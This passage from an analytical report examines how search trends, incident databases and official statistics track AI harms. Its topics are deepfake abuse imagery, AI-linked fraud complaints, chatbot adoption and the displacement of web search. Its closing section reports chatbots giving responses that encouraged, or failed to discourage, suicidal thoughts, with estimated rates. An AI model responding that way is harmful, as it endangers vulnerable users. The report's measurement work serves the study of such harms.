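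It is hard to know why the number of still images fell, though offenders may have moved to video or analysts may have spent more of their time on video. The fall did not last. The IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than in all of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, slightly below the number in the table, but the difference is too small to matter.

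Reports from children also increased. By early October 2026, Report Remove, a service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline, had already received more reports of faked or manipulated images than in all of 2025. The number of reports depends on whether children know about the service, but not on where analysts choose to look. Since the two counts have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the harm grew in 2026.

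### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The same $893 million appears in one of AIM's composite entries on AI-driven fraud, so AIM treats more than 22,000 complaints as only part of a single incident.

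A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading program" could therefore be included even if the fraudster never used AI. Victims who mistook a cloned voice for a relative's, and still do not suspect software was involved, are left out. The count will probably rise as more people learn what AI can do, even if AI-enabled fraud stays at the same level.

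Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and the FBI takes the difference as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the difference could also mean that most investment scammers didn't use AI. Victims of voice-cloning "distress" scams, in which a relative seems to be calling in an emergency, reported losses of just over $5 million. That is surprisingly little given how much publicity these scams receive, though most fraud victims never complain to the authorities.

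Figures for overall fraud cover more years but are less informative about AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024 and $20.9 billion in 2025. The FTC recorded about $16 billion in losses for 2025, up about 25 percent. The number of fraud reports rose more slowly, from 2.6 million to roughly 3 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026). An FTC official attributed part of the rise in losses to a sharp increase in the number of people who lost $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

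The two agencies' totals should not be added because some complaints may appear in both. The FTC's network collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies.

The two totals also can't serve as proxies for AI-enabled fraud. Imposter scams have been the most common type of fraud in the FTC's data since 2020, before cheap voice cloning was widely available, and they drew over a million reports in 2025. If imposters switched from reading a script to using a cloned voice, AI-enabled fraud could grow enormously without changing the totals. The totals could also rise because of cryptocurrency or a new wave of scam text messages.

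### Attention and reports by year

The following table compares searches for deepfakes with records of misuse, excluding Amazon's reports. The 2024 figure is a range because it is unclear how many of those reports had the AI box ticked.

| Year | Search index for "deepfake", South Korea | AI-related reports to NCMEC | Index points per 1,000 reports | AI images and videos found by the IWF | FBI complaints that mention AI |
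|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47–78 | 4,700 | 10–17 | – | Not counted |
| 2024 | 47–78 (to August) | 36,000–67,000 | 0.7–2.2 | about 7,040 | Not counted |
| 2025 | – | about 400,000 | – | 8,029 | 22,364 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | 6,310 (images only, first half) | – |

(A dash marks a gap in the comparison.)

Between 2023 and 2024, attention per report fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level, even on the assumptions that make the fall smallest. Nearly all of the change comes from a rise in the number of reports. The search index can't have fallen by more than 40 percent and may have risen, so the fall in the ratio shouldn't be read as dramatic novelty decay. NCMEC had only begun to track the category in January 2023. In the terms of R = p × H, p started close to zero and rose quickly as companies learned to use the new checkbox.

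The searches and the reports also cover different places and harms. The searches come from South Korea and are mostly about adult celebrities, while the reports come from around the world and concern children. A better comparison would use British searches, separated into still images and videos, and the IWF's counts for the same months. It would also need to allow for changes in how much time analysts spent on each kind of material.

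The table has no column for news coverage because articles about AI-made abuse often report NCMEC's or the IWF's latest figures. A year with two announcements would get more coverage than a year with one, regardless of any change in the harm to children. Researchers using news volume here should first remove articles that only report such statistics.

### Whether new variants keep the subject new

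Deepfakes remain in the news, and their share of AIID incidents has risen in recent years, according to TIME's figures. Atherton's summary for August to October 2025 lists 38 of the 101 new AIID incidents under deepfakes. The summary for February to April 2026 lists 22 synthetic-media scams and 11 cases of sexual abuse or harassment, not counting any political fakes. The two summaries use different categories, so they can't establish a trend, but deepfakes still make up a large part of the database eight years after the first wave of interest.

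The simplest explanation is that there are more of them. The IWF's counts and the children's reports support this for abuse imagery, and most deepfake tools have become cheaper and easier to use. An increase could raise coverage even as the public gets used to the subject.

It is also possible that new variants keep replacing old ones in the news. For two variants, the equation for attention becomes

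A = c₁ × H₁ + c₂ × H₂ + N

Suppose the old variant is a fake celebrity advertisement and the new one is a live video call with a fake executive. In the first year there are 100 cases of the old variant, which draw one unit of attention each, and none of the new. Three years later there are 400 cases of the old variant, which draw 0.1 units each, and 60 of the new, which draw one unit each. With N at zero, total attention is 100 units in both years (400 × 0.1 + 60 × 1 in the later year). A chart of attention to "deepfakes" is therefore flat, although the total number of cases has more than quadrupled and interest in each case of the old variant has fallen by nine tenths.

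In his 2025 summary, Atherton writes that the surprise is "how ordinary" deepfake-enabled fraud has become, but he then singles out a Teams meeting in which fraudsters reportedly posed as a bank's chief executive and finance chief. This attempt drew more comment than many of the successful scams, even though the bank recognised the fraud and stopped the payment.

The same summary describes an investment fraud called Quantum AI, which has reportedly operated in many countries since around 2020. Atherton is turning one incident, number 1236, into a central record for the whole network. This makes sense for an archive, since the reports describe a continuing operation, but further victims of an old scheme may then add nothing to the incident count, though a new scheme will still get its own entry.

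The Balkan scams that Atherton added to the database in 2026 are the best evidence that older variants go unrecorded. Local media had covered many of these fake celebrity advertisements long before then. The delay probably had more to do with the language of the reports than with any loss of interest, since contributors rely mainly on English-language news.

The IWF's announcements follow a similar pattern. In January 2026 the IWF led with the rise in videos, which were new, when the number of still images had fallen. By October the rate of still images was higher than before, and they were the main news again. So an older variant can return to the headlines when its numbers rise far enough, at least if an organisation keeps counting it and has a reason to publish the result, which no organisation does for fake advertisements for joint-pain cream.

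To tell whether coverage is growing because there are more cases or because new variants renew interest, researchers would need to count articles per confirmed case for each variant and year. If new variants are renewing interest, coverage per video should start high and then fall, as coverage per still image did earlier. If coverage has grown only because there are more cases, old and new variants of similar severity should draw about the same number of articles per case.

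## AI adoption and the move from search engines to chatbots

Attention signals are easier to check against adoption than against misuse. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, and several firms estimate visits to its website, but nobody knows how many deepfakes exist. Adoption can also make the signals less reliable, because someone who asks a chatbot a question may no longer type it into a search engine.

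### The slump of summer 2023

In June 2023, seven months after its launch, ChatGPT lost visitors for the first time. Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly 'isn't booming anymore,' Google A.I. researcher says*, reported estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb that visits to the site had fallen by 9.7 percent in a month and unique visitors by 5.7 percent. Google searches for ChatGPT were also falling. François Chollet, the Google researcher, blamed the school holidays and noted that searches for the video game Minecraft were rising at the same time. He argued that growth in a booming product normally hides any seasonal dip, as it had for the early iPhone and Facebook, so a visible dip suggested that "ChatGPT adoption is now stagnating".

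OpenAI's figures put ChatGPT at under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million in August, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025). They put it at more than 900 million in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

Chollet was probably right about the holidays but wrong about what they implied. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein, 2026) found that searches for ChatGPT in Google's "Science" category followed the academic calendar in 2024–25, with sharp dips around the winter and mid-year breaks. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between January and August 2025, so a product can have a holiday dip while it is growing quickly.

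The claim about stagnation was not baseless either. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, a World Bank study, used estimates from the analytics firm Semrush:

| | Visits per month | Users per month | Visits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.55 billion | 378 million | 4.1 |
| April 2024 | 2.09 billion | 391 million | 5.4 |
| April 2025 | 4.46 billion | 555 million | 8.0 |

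In the first of these two years, the number of users in Semrush's data grew by only 3 percent, so adoption measured by user numbers nearly stalled. But those users were visiting more often, and in the second year visits more than doubled.

In the World Bank's earlier study, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu and Wang (2025) reached much the same conclusion as Chollet. With data up to March 2024, they thought the plateau since mid-2023 hinted at "market saturation". Yet surveys they cite from the same months showed growth. The share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in July 2023 to 23 percent in February 2024, and the share of US firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in September to 5.4 percent in February. The share of people who have "ever used" a product rarely falls, so the first survey was unlikely to show a decline, but it does show that the group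 grew by more than a quarter.

### Why searches stop following use

People search for a new product to find out what it is and where to get it. Once they have the app on their phone, they have little reason to search for it again. Others keep using Google to reach the website. One person who searches for "chatgpt" every morning adds about 30 searches a month, while 30 people who open the app add none. The search index can therefore underestimate or overestimate use, depending on how people get to the chatbot.

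Visits to ChatGPT's website have a similar problem. Epoch AI found that they grew about 1.5-fold between November 2024 and November 2025, while weekly users grew about threefold, so web visits per user fell by about half. Web traffic had been flat since September, which would have looked like another plateau. Meanwhile, people had downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in a year. Its users were spending 17 minutes a day in it, 6 percent more than in March, and users of Google's Gemini app were spending 11 minutes a day, more than double the March figure.

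This seems to conflict with the World Bank's finding that visits per user rose by half in the year to April 2025. But Semrush mainly counts people who visit the website, and includes app use only where it can observe it. People who still used the website could have visited it more often while a growing share of all users never visited it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which uses the company's own data for individual plans, also reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time.

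AI also reaches people through products they already have. Google has built it into search, and Meta has put an assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, where people can use it without searching for "Meta AI" first. Meta claims the assistant has a billion monthly users, although Epoch AI suspects that some of them triggered it by accident. People also switch between chatbots. Gemini's monthly users grew by about 30 percent between August and November 2025 and ChatGPT's by 5 percent, so a chart of searches for ChatGPT alone would have missed much of the growth.

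Traffic estimates also have breaks. ChatGPT moved to a new web address in May 2024, which led to double counting for a time, so Liu and colleagues compare one April with the next to avoid it. Semrush also revises its past figures when it changes its methods. Liu and Wang put ChatGPT's monthly users at 500 million in March 2024, but the revised figure for April 2024 is 391 million. Joining the two series would create an apparent drop of about a fifth in one month.

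### Comparing places and comparing years

Searches may still show where people are taking up a new tool, at least early on. In *The Emerging AI Divide in the United States*, Daepp and Counts (2024) analysed billions of Bing searches from the first six months after ChatGPT's launch. In the typical county, about 6 searches in 10,000 mentioned ChatGPT. The rate was highest in West Coast states and lowest along the Gulf Coast and in Appalachia. It was 7.7 per 10,000 in the tenth of counties with the most college graduates and 2.8 in the tenth with the fewest.

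Bing's rates for each state had a correlation of 0.86 with Google's search index, which is good evidence that the map does not depend on who happens to use Bing. The correlation does not show that searches measure use, because both series would miss someone who heard about ChatGPT from a colleague and went straight to the website. In a March 2023 poll, people with postgraduate degrees were almost twice as likely to have heard of ChatGPT as people with no more than a high school education. This gives some independent support, although having heard of ChatGPT is also not the same as using it.

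Daepp and Counts call search "a crude proxy for actual usage" and warn that people may drop out of the data once they have found the tool. They limited the study to six months partly for that reason. Over a longer period, dropping out could reverse the map. Suppose people search for a chatbot only in the year they discover it:

| Per 100 residents | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Discover it in year 1 | 40 | 10 |
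| Discover it in year 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Users at the end of year 2 | 50 | 40 |

In the second year, State B has three times as many searches, but State A still has more users.

Comparisons between countries may already have this problem. Ben-Zion and colleagues put searches for ChatGPT in the Science category on a common scale for five countries. India averaged 60, the US 24 and the UK 20, and they inferred that Indians had adopted it most intensively for science. The World Bank's traffic data suggest the opposite for general use. In April 2025, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income countries such as India. Epoch AI reports that India has over twice as many ChatGPT users as the US, but India has about four times the population. The index covers only one category of search, so India may still lead in schoolwork, but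 the index would be badly wrong as a ranking of overall adoption.

Liu and Wang provide the best evidence that searches track use over time. They compared the search index for "ChatGPT" with traffic in each country month by month. When searches were 10 percent higher, visits were typically about 6 percent higher and the number of users about 4 percent higher. Searches for "AI" had a much weaker relationship with visits and none with users, so the product's name was a far better query than the name of the technology. However, the data end in March 2024, and the launch produced a huge rise in both searches and visits in nearly every country, which probably accounts for much of the relationship. The test could not show whether searches would keep following use once most users had the app.

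Liu and Wang used search data to check the traffic data. Both levelled off in mid-2023, but their agreement was weaker evidence of a plateau than it seemed, because both missed some use in apps and all use inside other products.

### Surveys and browsing panels

Surveys can include people who never visit the website, and browsing panels record what people do without relying on their memory. In a browsing panel, households agree to let a company track the sites they visit. Two recent studies use the American panel run by the analytics company Comscore. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, followed households from 2021 to 2024, and Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, covered October 2024 to July 2025. Their results and those of several surveys give very different impressions of how common AI use is in the US:

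| Who counts as a user | When | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that visited ChatGPT on a home computer that month | October 2024 | 4.6% | Shi and colleagues |
| Firms that use AI | February 2024 | 5.4% | Liu and Wang |
| Adults who have ever used ChatGPT | February 2024 | 23% | Liu and Wang |
| Employed people who have used generative AI at work | August and November 2024 | 26.4% | Blank and colleagues |
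| People who have used generative AI outside work | August and November 2024 | 33.7% | Blank and colleagues |
| Registered voters who used ChatGPT in the past week | Late 2025 | 35% | Epoch AI |

Much of the gap between firms and workers probably comes from people who use AI that their employer does not provide. In Epoch AI's poll, 36 percent of those who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, but only 18 percent had a job that provided a chatbot. Surveys of firms also usually count a company with ten staff the same as one with ten thousand. All surveys miss people who do not realise that a product contains AI.

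The panel's figure of 4.6 percent greatly underestimates how many people use ChatGPT, mainly because the panel leaves out phones. Even Google reached only about 49 percent of the households each month. A panel is more useful for following the same households over time. In Shi and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's reach rose to a peak of nearly 7.9 percent, while Google's stayed the same. Households evidently added ChatGPT without giving up Google, though reach does not measure how often they used either.

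Growth in AI use also varies by country. In Epoch AI's polls, the share of American voters who used AI at least once or twice a week rose only from 36.5 percent in the summer of 2025 to 38.9 percent in November. A flat American search chart for those months would have roughly matched the trend in the number of American users but not the growth worldwide.

### Whether people with a chatbot search less

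Shi and colleagues used two methods to test whether ChatGPT reduces searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. In the first, they compared 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly (at least three weeks in a row) with households that started later. The new users had been making about 35 searches a week. They made about 9 more a week than expected in the first four weeks, but about 14 fewer by weeks 20 to 30, a fall of 39 percent.

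ChatGPT may not have caused the fall. Someone who starts looking for a job may try ChatGPT and search more on Google in the same week, then search less once they have found work. The early rise is consistent with this explanation, but it could also have come from people checking what the chatbot had told them.

The second method avoids the problem by using a date that households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT Search, which looks up current information on the web. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT:

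| Average change after 5 February | ChatGPT sessions per week | Searches per week |
|---|---|---|
| All households | +0.12 | 0.0 |
| Households that had searched less | +0.11 | −3.7 |
| Households that had searched more | +0.13 | +2.9 |

Overall, searches did not change detectably, though the margin of error is wide enough that they could have risen or fallen by nearly four a week. Searches fell by 36 percent among households that had searched relatively little. They rose among the other households, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

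Even the 36 percent estimate calls for some caution. Those households gained about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks and lost about 34 searches in the same time, and one conversation is unlikely to replace that many searches. Conversations they would have had anyway may have replaced more searches once ChatGPT could look things up, and some of the extra use may have been on phones, which the panel does not record. The effect may also be smaller than estimated.

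By late 2026 the possible effect was much larger. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry puts ChatGPT's "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's volume. OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If the figure is right and every one of those queries would otherwise have gone to Google, Google would have lost a sixth of its searches (20 out of 120). The loss could be smaller, because people ask chatbots things they would never have searched for. It could also be larger, because OpenAI leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers without looking anything up, and people use other chatbots too.

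### What this does to the search index and pageviews

A search index measures a query's share of all searches, so a one-sixth fall in searches would not lower every index by a sixth. Suppose chatbots replace 10 percent of all Google searches but 40 percent of those about getting money back from a scammer. The index for that query falls by a third (0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67). The index for a query that loses 10 percent of its searches stays the same, and the index for one that loses none rises by 11 percent, even though nobody has become more interested in it.

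Searches probably decline most when a chatbot's answer is all the user needs. Blank and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who adopted chatbots made fewer searches for information but just as many to reach a particular site. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in visits from searches. After February 2025, these visits fell by about 46 percent for online tools and 27 percent for consumer brands' sites, but showed no detectable change for social media and adult sites. These estimates are only weakly significant, and none of the declines is clear under an alternative method.

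Pageviews are more exposed, since they are absolute counts and depend on people clicking through. In Shi and colleagues' data, people went on to another website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in ten months. The difference per question may be even greater, since a session can contain many questions. However, many conversations, such as those about drafting an email, give no reason to visit a website.

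Google's AI summaries can reduce Wikipedia pageviews without reducing searches, because someone who stops at the summary has still made a search but doesn't open the Wikipedia article. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead usually adds to neither count. If pageviews about a subject fall while searches stay steady, summaries are a likely cause.

The Wikimedia Foundation attributes the roughly 8 percent fall in human views of Wikipedia in 2025 to chatbots and these summaries. In research that Blank and colleagues cite, the articles most similar to what a chatbot would write lost the most views after ChatGPT's release, which supports at least part of that explanation. An article on a simple, factual subject may therefore lose much more than 8 percent. When an AI company's software fetches an article to answer a question, the page may gain a bot view in place of a human one, so a total that includes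 bots could rise even as fewer people read Wikipedia.

### Telling a move to chatbots from lost interest

Searches about an AI harm may now fall for at least three reasons: the harm has declined, people have lost interest, or they are asking chatbots instead. One way to separate the last two is to look at searches for a subject that was never new, such as kinetic energy. Students need to learn about it every year, so a fall in those searches would suggest a move to chatbots rather than fading novelty.

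Ben-Zion and colleagues found that the worldwide search index fell by 28 percent for kinetic energy and 40 percent for Newton's laws of motion between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years. Searches still rose during term and dropped in the holidays, and the weekly figures for the two years had a correlation of 0.92 for kinetic energy and 0.84 for Newton's laws. Views of the Wikipedia article on kinetic energy also fell, by 24 percent in English, 56 percent in Spanish and 73 percent in Hindi. Students were apparently still studying physics but getting more of their answers elsewhere.

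The country figures fit this explanation less well. If chatbots were the cause, searches should have fallen most where people use chatbots most. Yet searches for kinetic energy fell by only 3 percent in the US and 8 percent in the UK. India had by far the highest index for ChatGPT in science, but its searches fell by less than the world average on all four topics compared across countries. Part of the fall in the search index could reflect growth in other searches, although that would not explain the fall in Wikipedia views. Chatbots are still the most plausible main cause, but researchers can't assume that the effect is the same size in every country.

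The same comparison could work for AI harms. Suppose the index for "voice cloning scam" falls from 100 to 40 over two years, while the index for familiar frauds falls from 100 to 70, even though those frauds are no less common than before. A move to chatbots could explain the drop to 70. The further 43 percent fall, from 70 to 40, needs another explanation, such as less interest or less harm. The comparison only works if people ask the same sort of question about both, because chatbots replace some kinds of search more than others.

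Other clues can help:

| | Lost interest | Move to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually a steep fall within days or weeks of an event | A gradual fall over months or years |
| Searches for an explanation or advice | Fall | Fall |
| Searches for a particular site or video | Fall | Mostly hold up |
| Posts and comments about new cases | Fall | Hold up |

The speed of a fall in searches does not show conclusively whether people lost interest or moved to chatbots. A gradual fall does not rule out lost interest, because habituation across repeated events can also take years. A sudden fall could still reflect a move to chatbots, since a new feature can shift many searches at once, as ChatGPT Search may have done in some households.

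The third row matters for deepfakes. Most of the popular South Korean searches for them seemed to come from people who wanted to find or make sexual images, which a written answer can't replace. But a victim who wants an image removed can easily ask a chatbot how to do it. If victims switch to chatbots, the search index will increasingly reflect demand for the material, even if the number of victims and their need for help stay the same.

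Searches by people with a problem to solve, such as "loss of smell" during the pandemic, can track harm better than general searches, but they are probably also among the easiest for chatbots to replace. Liu and Wang found a hint of this shift in another kind of query, with people making fewer searches containing "learn" in countries and months with more ChatGPT use. The questions that victims once typed into Google may now be in chatbot companies' logs. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users talk about suicide, but there is no public chart of how many ask what to do about a cloned voice or a fake nude.

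## Ways to correct attention signals

Researchers have tried four ways to separate changes in harm from changes in attention. They refit the signal against official data, control for attention in a regression, estimate harm and exposure separately, or average many measures into one index.

### Refitting against official data

Google Flu Trends, which badly overestimated flu in 2012–13, kept the same weights on its queries for years at a time. Yang and colleagues designed their flu model, ARGO, so that the weights could change every week. ARGO estimates the current week's flu level, which the CDC has not yet published, from earlier CDC figures and current searches:

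y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ × y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ × Xᵢ(t) + error

Here y(t) is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week t, and Xᵢ(t) is the volume of searches for term i, both on a logarithmic scale. The first sum runs over the previous 52 weeks and the second over 100 search terms. The α weights carry forward the recent level of flu and its seasonal pattern. The β weights convert search volume into estimated illness, so they must change whenever c, the attention per case, changes.

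Each week the model adds the newest CDC figure, drops the oldest week and estimates all the weights again. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which used the method in eight Latin American countries, fitted it to the latest 104 weeks. A penalty in the fitting step sets the weight of unhelpful inputs to zero. On average, only 14 of the 100 terms kept a weight in a given week, compared with the 45 queries in Google Flu Trends. The α terms, which represent past flu levels, also steady the estimate. If a news story doubles the searches after a month of low flu, these terms hold the estimate down.

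Yang and colleagues found that their method had smaller errors than Google's on every measure they used. Later versions also did well against newer methods. *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data* (Ning, Yang and Kou, 2019) reports 30 percent less error for US regions, across nine years of data, than the best alternative tested. *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2021) reports an average reduction of 28 percent for individual states.

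A harder test is whether the searches make estimates more accurate than the official figures alone. A model that uses only the past 52 weeks of CDC data is already fairly accurate, because flu rarely changes much in a week. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* found that a state version of ARGO was more accurate than both such a model and Google Flu Trends. But that version also used electronic health records, so the searches may not account for all of the improvement.

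For COVID-19 the gain was smaller and less certain. In *Forecasting the COVID-19 Epidemic by Integrating Symptom Search Behavior Into Predictive Models*, Rabiolo, Alladio and colleagues (2021) made two-week forecasts for nine countries with and without data on symptom searches. Adding the searches lowered the median error by 17 percent, from 1.87 to 1.56, but the benefit varied by country and period. The two errors are also hard to compare, because they forecast a single score that summarised all the model's inputs, and adding searches to the inputs changes that score.

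Refitting handles slow novelty decay better than fast decay. Suppose searches per case fall by 10 percent a year. A model that relied on searches alone and gave equal weight to the past two years would assume about 11 percent more searches per case than there are today, so its estimate of illness would be about 10 percent too low. If searches per case halved every year, the model would assume more than twice today's level, and its estimate would be less than half the true figure. ARGO would do better in both cases because it also uses the latest official figures.

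ARGO stops working when the official series ends, because nothing is left to correct the weights. For most AI harms, no such series has ever existed. California's reports of self-driving car collisions could serve as one, but companies must file them within ten days, so an estimate from searches would save little time. ARGO would also copy any distortion in the official record. When NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025, a refitted model would have treated the drop in reports as a rise in searches per crash.

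### Attention as a control variable

Where there is no official record, researchers can try to remove the effect of publicity from a news-based incident count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, the 2026 paper that found almost no agreement between the AIID and California's collision reports, also does this for deepfakes. Its data are 296 AIID incidents, covered in 1,114 reports, between March 2017 and September 2025.

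The researchers first corrected for late reports. Since 2021, half of the incidents had reached the database within a day and 97.7 percent within four months. They therefore raised the counts for the last four months, by up to five times for the most recent month.

Next they needed to measure exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so they used stars, a kind of public bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's value every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use.

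They then fitted a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than pure chance would allow:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × searches + log(exposure)

"Searches" is the worldwide monthly search index for "deepfake", measured in standard deviations from its average. One standard deviation is about 24 points on Google's scale. The exposure term has no estimated coefficient, so the model has a built-in assumption that twice as many stars mean twice as many incidents.

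| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.112 | 0.177 | 0.526 |
| Time squared | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Searches | 0.633 | 0.408 | 0.121 |

A coefficient of 0.633 means that when searches are one standard deviation higher, the model predicts 1.88 times as many incidents (e^0.633). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 15 percent fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data do not clearly show that searches are related to incidents.

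In the last step, the researchers compared the actual count with the expected one. If the expected count for a month is five incidents and the database has eight, the residual is log(8 ÷ 5) = 0.47. They treated these residuals as a measure of risk with the effects of publicity and the spread of tools removed, and used an algorithm to find lasting shifts. The main result was an upward shift in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the residuals averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline, and the researchers concluded that deepfakes had become a permanent problem. The raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the correction seemed to have revealed the change a year before the raw counts did.

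### What the control removes

The search-volume term is supposed to capture publicity, but people also search more when there is more harm. Suppose the number of deepfake scams triples, incidents triple with it, and searches rise by one standard deviation because victims and their families are looking for help. The model attributes a factor of 1.88 to publicity, which leaves an apparent rise of only 1.6 times (3 ÷ 1.88). The control has removed almost half of the final level, even though all of the growth was real.

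A second problem is that the fixed coefficient assumes a given rise in searches went with the same proportional rise in incidents in 2018 as in 2025, which rules out one form of novelty decay. If a one-standard-deviation rise in searches now brings in only 1.2 times as many entries, because contributors no longer bother with familiar cases, dividing by 1.88 understates the harm in such a month by 36 percent. Adding the product of searches and time to the regression would let the effect change over time, but the database had only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before 2022, which is probably too few to estimate the change.

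The exposure measure has a similar weakness, because GitHub stars are also an attention signal. People star a tool when they discover it, and each person adds only one star, however often they use the tool afterwards. Stars also don't count people who make deepfakes in an app or with a chatbot such as Grok.

The time terms make the residuals a poor measure of how much harm there is. The expected count includes a curve for growth over time, so the residuals show departures from that curve as well as from what publicity and tools would predict. If deepfake fraud had accelerated smoothly, the curve would have matched it and the residuals would have stayed near zero. The published formula also takes the logarithm of the monthly count, which is undefined for a month without incidents. Most months before 2022 had none, so the early residuals must depend on how the researchers filled those gaps.

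The researchers acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from how hard contributors look for them. They also note that the press ignored many early cases, which makes the baseline too low and the later rise too large.

### The break in March 2022

Roop and FaceFusion, the two face-swapping tools whose release the paper ties to the break, came out too late to explain it. The earliest saved version of Roop's code is from 28 May 2023, 14 months after the break. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, FaceFusion's GitHub page dates from 17 August 2023, 17 months after the break. Both releases fit the surge in the raw counts much better than they fit the break that the correction produced.

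The break also moves when the settings change:

| Setting | Start of the elevated period |
|---|---|
| Main model | March 2022 |
| Check with stars losing half their value in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Check with stars losing half their value in 24 months | September 2021 |
| More sensitive search for breaks | January 2023 |

The third row uses the same half-life as the main model but puts the break six months earlier. In the fourth row, the elevated period ends in January 2025 by the researchers' own threshold. Over the next eight months, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but GitHub stars had grown so much that the adjusted figure was back near its average. The researchers leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the denominator had grown faster than the incident count.

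They also had to choose how much random variation the regression allows. The best-fitting value left residuals too smooth for the algorithm to find breaks, so they used one that fitted worse. They report that the switch from a low to a high level appears with either value. The switch is believable, since raw incidents rose from 0.3 to 6.5 a month. But the raw counts already show it, and the correction was supposed to show when it happened and how much of it was real.

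Using the corrected series to judge policies is even riskier. The researchers found that risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its deepfake policy in August 2020 and rose sharply after Facebook's deepfake detection contest in December 2019, and both changes were statistically significant. But each test compared the three months before an event with the three months after, and in those years there was about one incident every three months.

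### Separate estimates of harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues, who described the filters between an event and a database entry, propose a correction that relies much less on attention. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods from the best sources available and compares their growth. If exposure grows and harm per unit of exposure falls, the trend is "Mitigating". If harm per unit of exposure rises while exposure grows or holds steady, it is "Escalating". Two other categories cover shrinking exposure, and "Unclassifiable" covers cases where the evidence is too weak.

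Their main example concerns conversations in which people in the US tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
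| Harmful responses per 100 relevant conversations | 60 | 33 | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, the total amount of harm rose, but a harmful response in any one conversation became a little over half as likely as before. Someone who looked only at the incident count might conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues based the estimates on ChatGPT's weekly users, scaled the number up to include other chatbots and took 18 percent as the American share. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied a figure OpenAI published in October 2025, that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they used OpenAI's ratings of its own models' responses to estimate that 60 percent of responses were undesirable until July 2025,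 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

Both estimates are proportional to the 0.15 percent figure. If the true share were 0.3 percent in both years, the numbers of conversations and harmful responses would double, and the last row of the table would stay the same. But OpenAI published only one figure, and the share may have changed. If it was 0.3 percent in 2024 and 0.15 percent in 2025, there were 8 million relevant conversations and 4.8 million harmful responses in 2024, and total harm fell in 2025 instead of rising by two thirds.

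The 0.15 percent appears in both harm and exposure, so it cancels out of harm per conversation. The user numbers also cancel out, except that they affect how much weight each month gets. That leaves the share of responses that OpenAI rated as undesirable. The finding that chatbots became safer is therefore OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to every other chatbot. If the others handled a third of the conversations and did not improve, harm per conversation would have fallen to about 0.70 of its earlier level, not 0.56.

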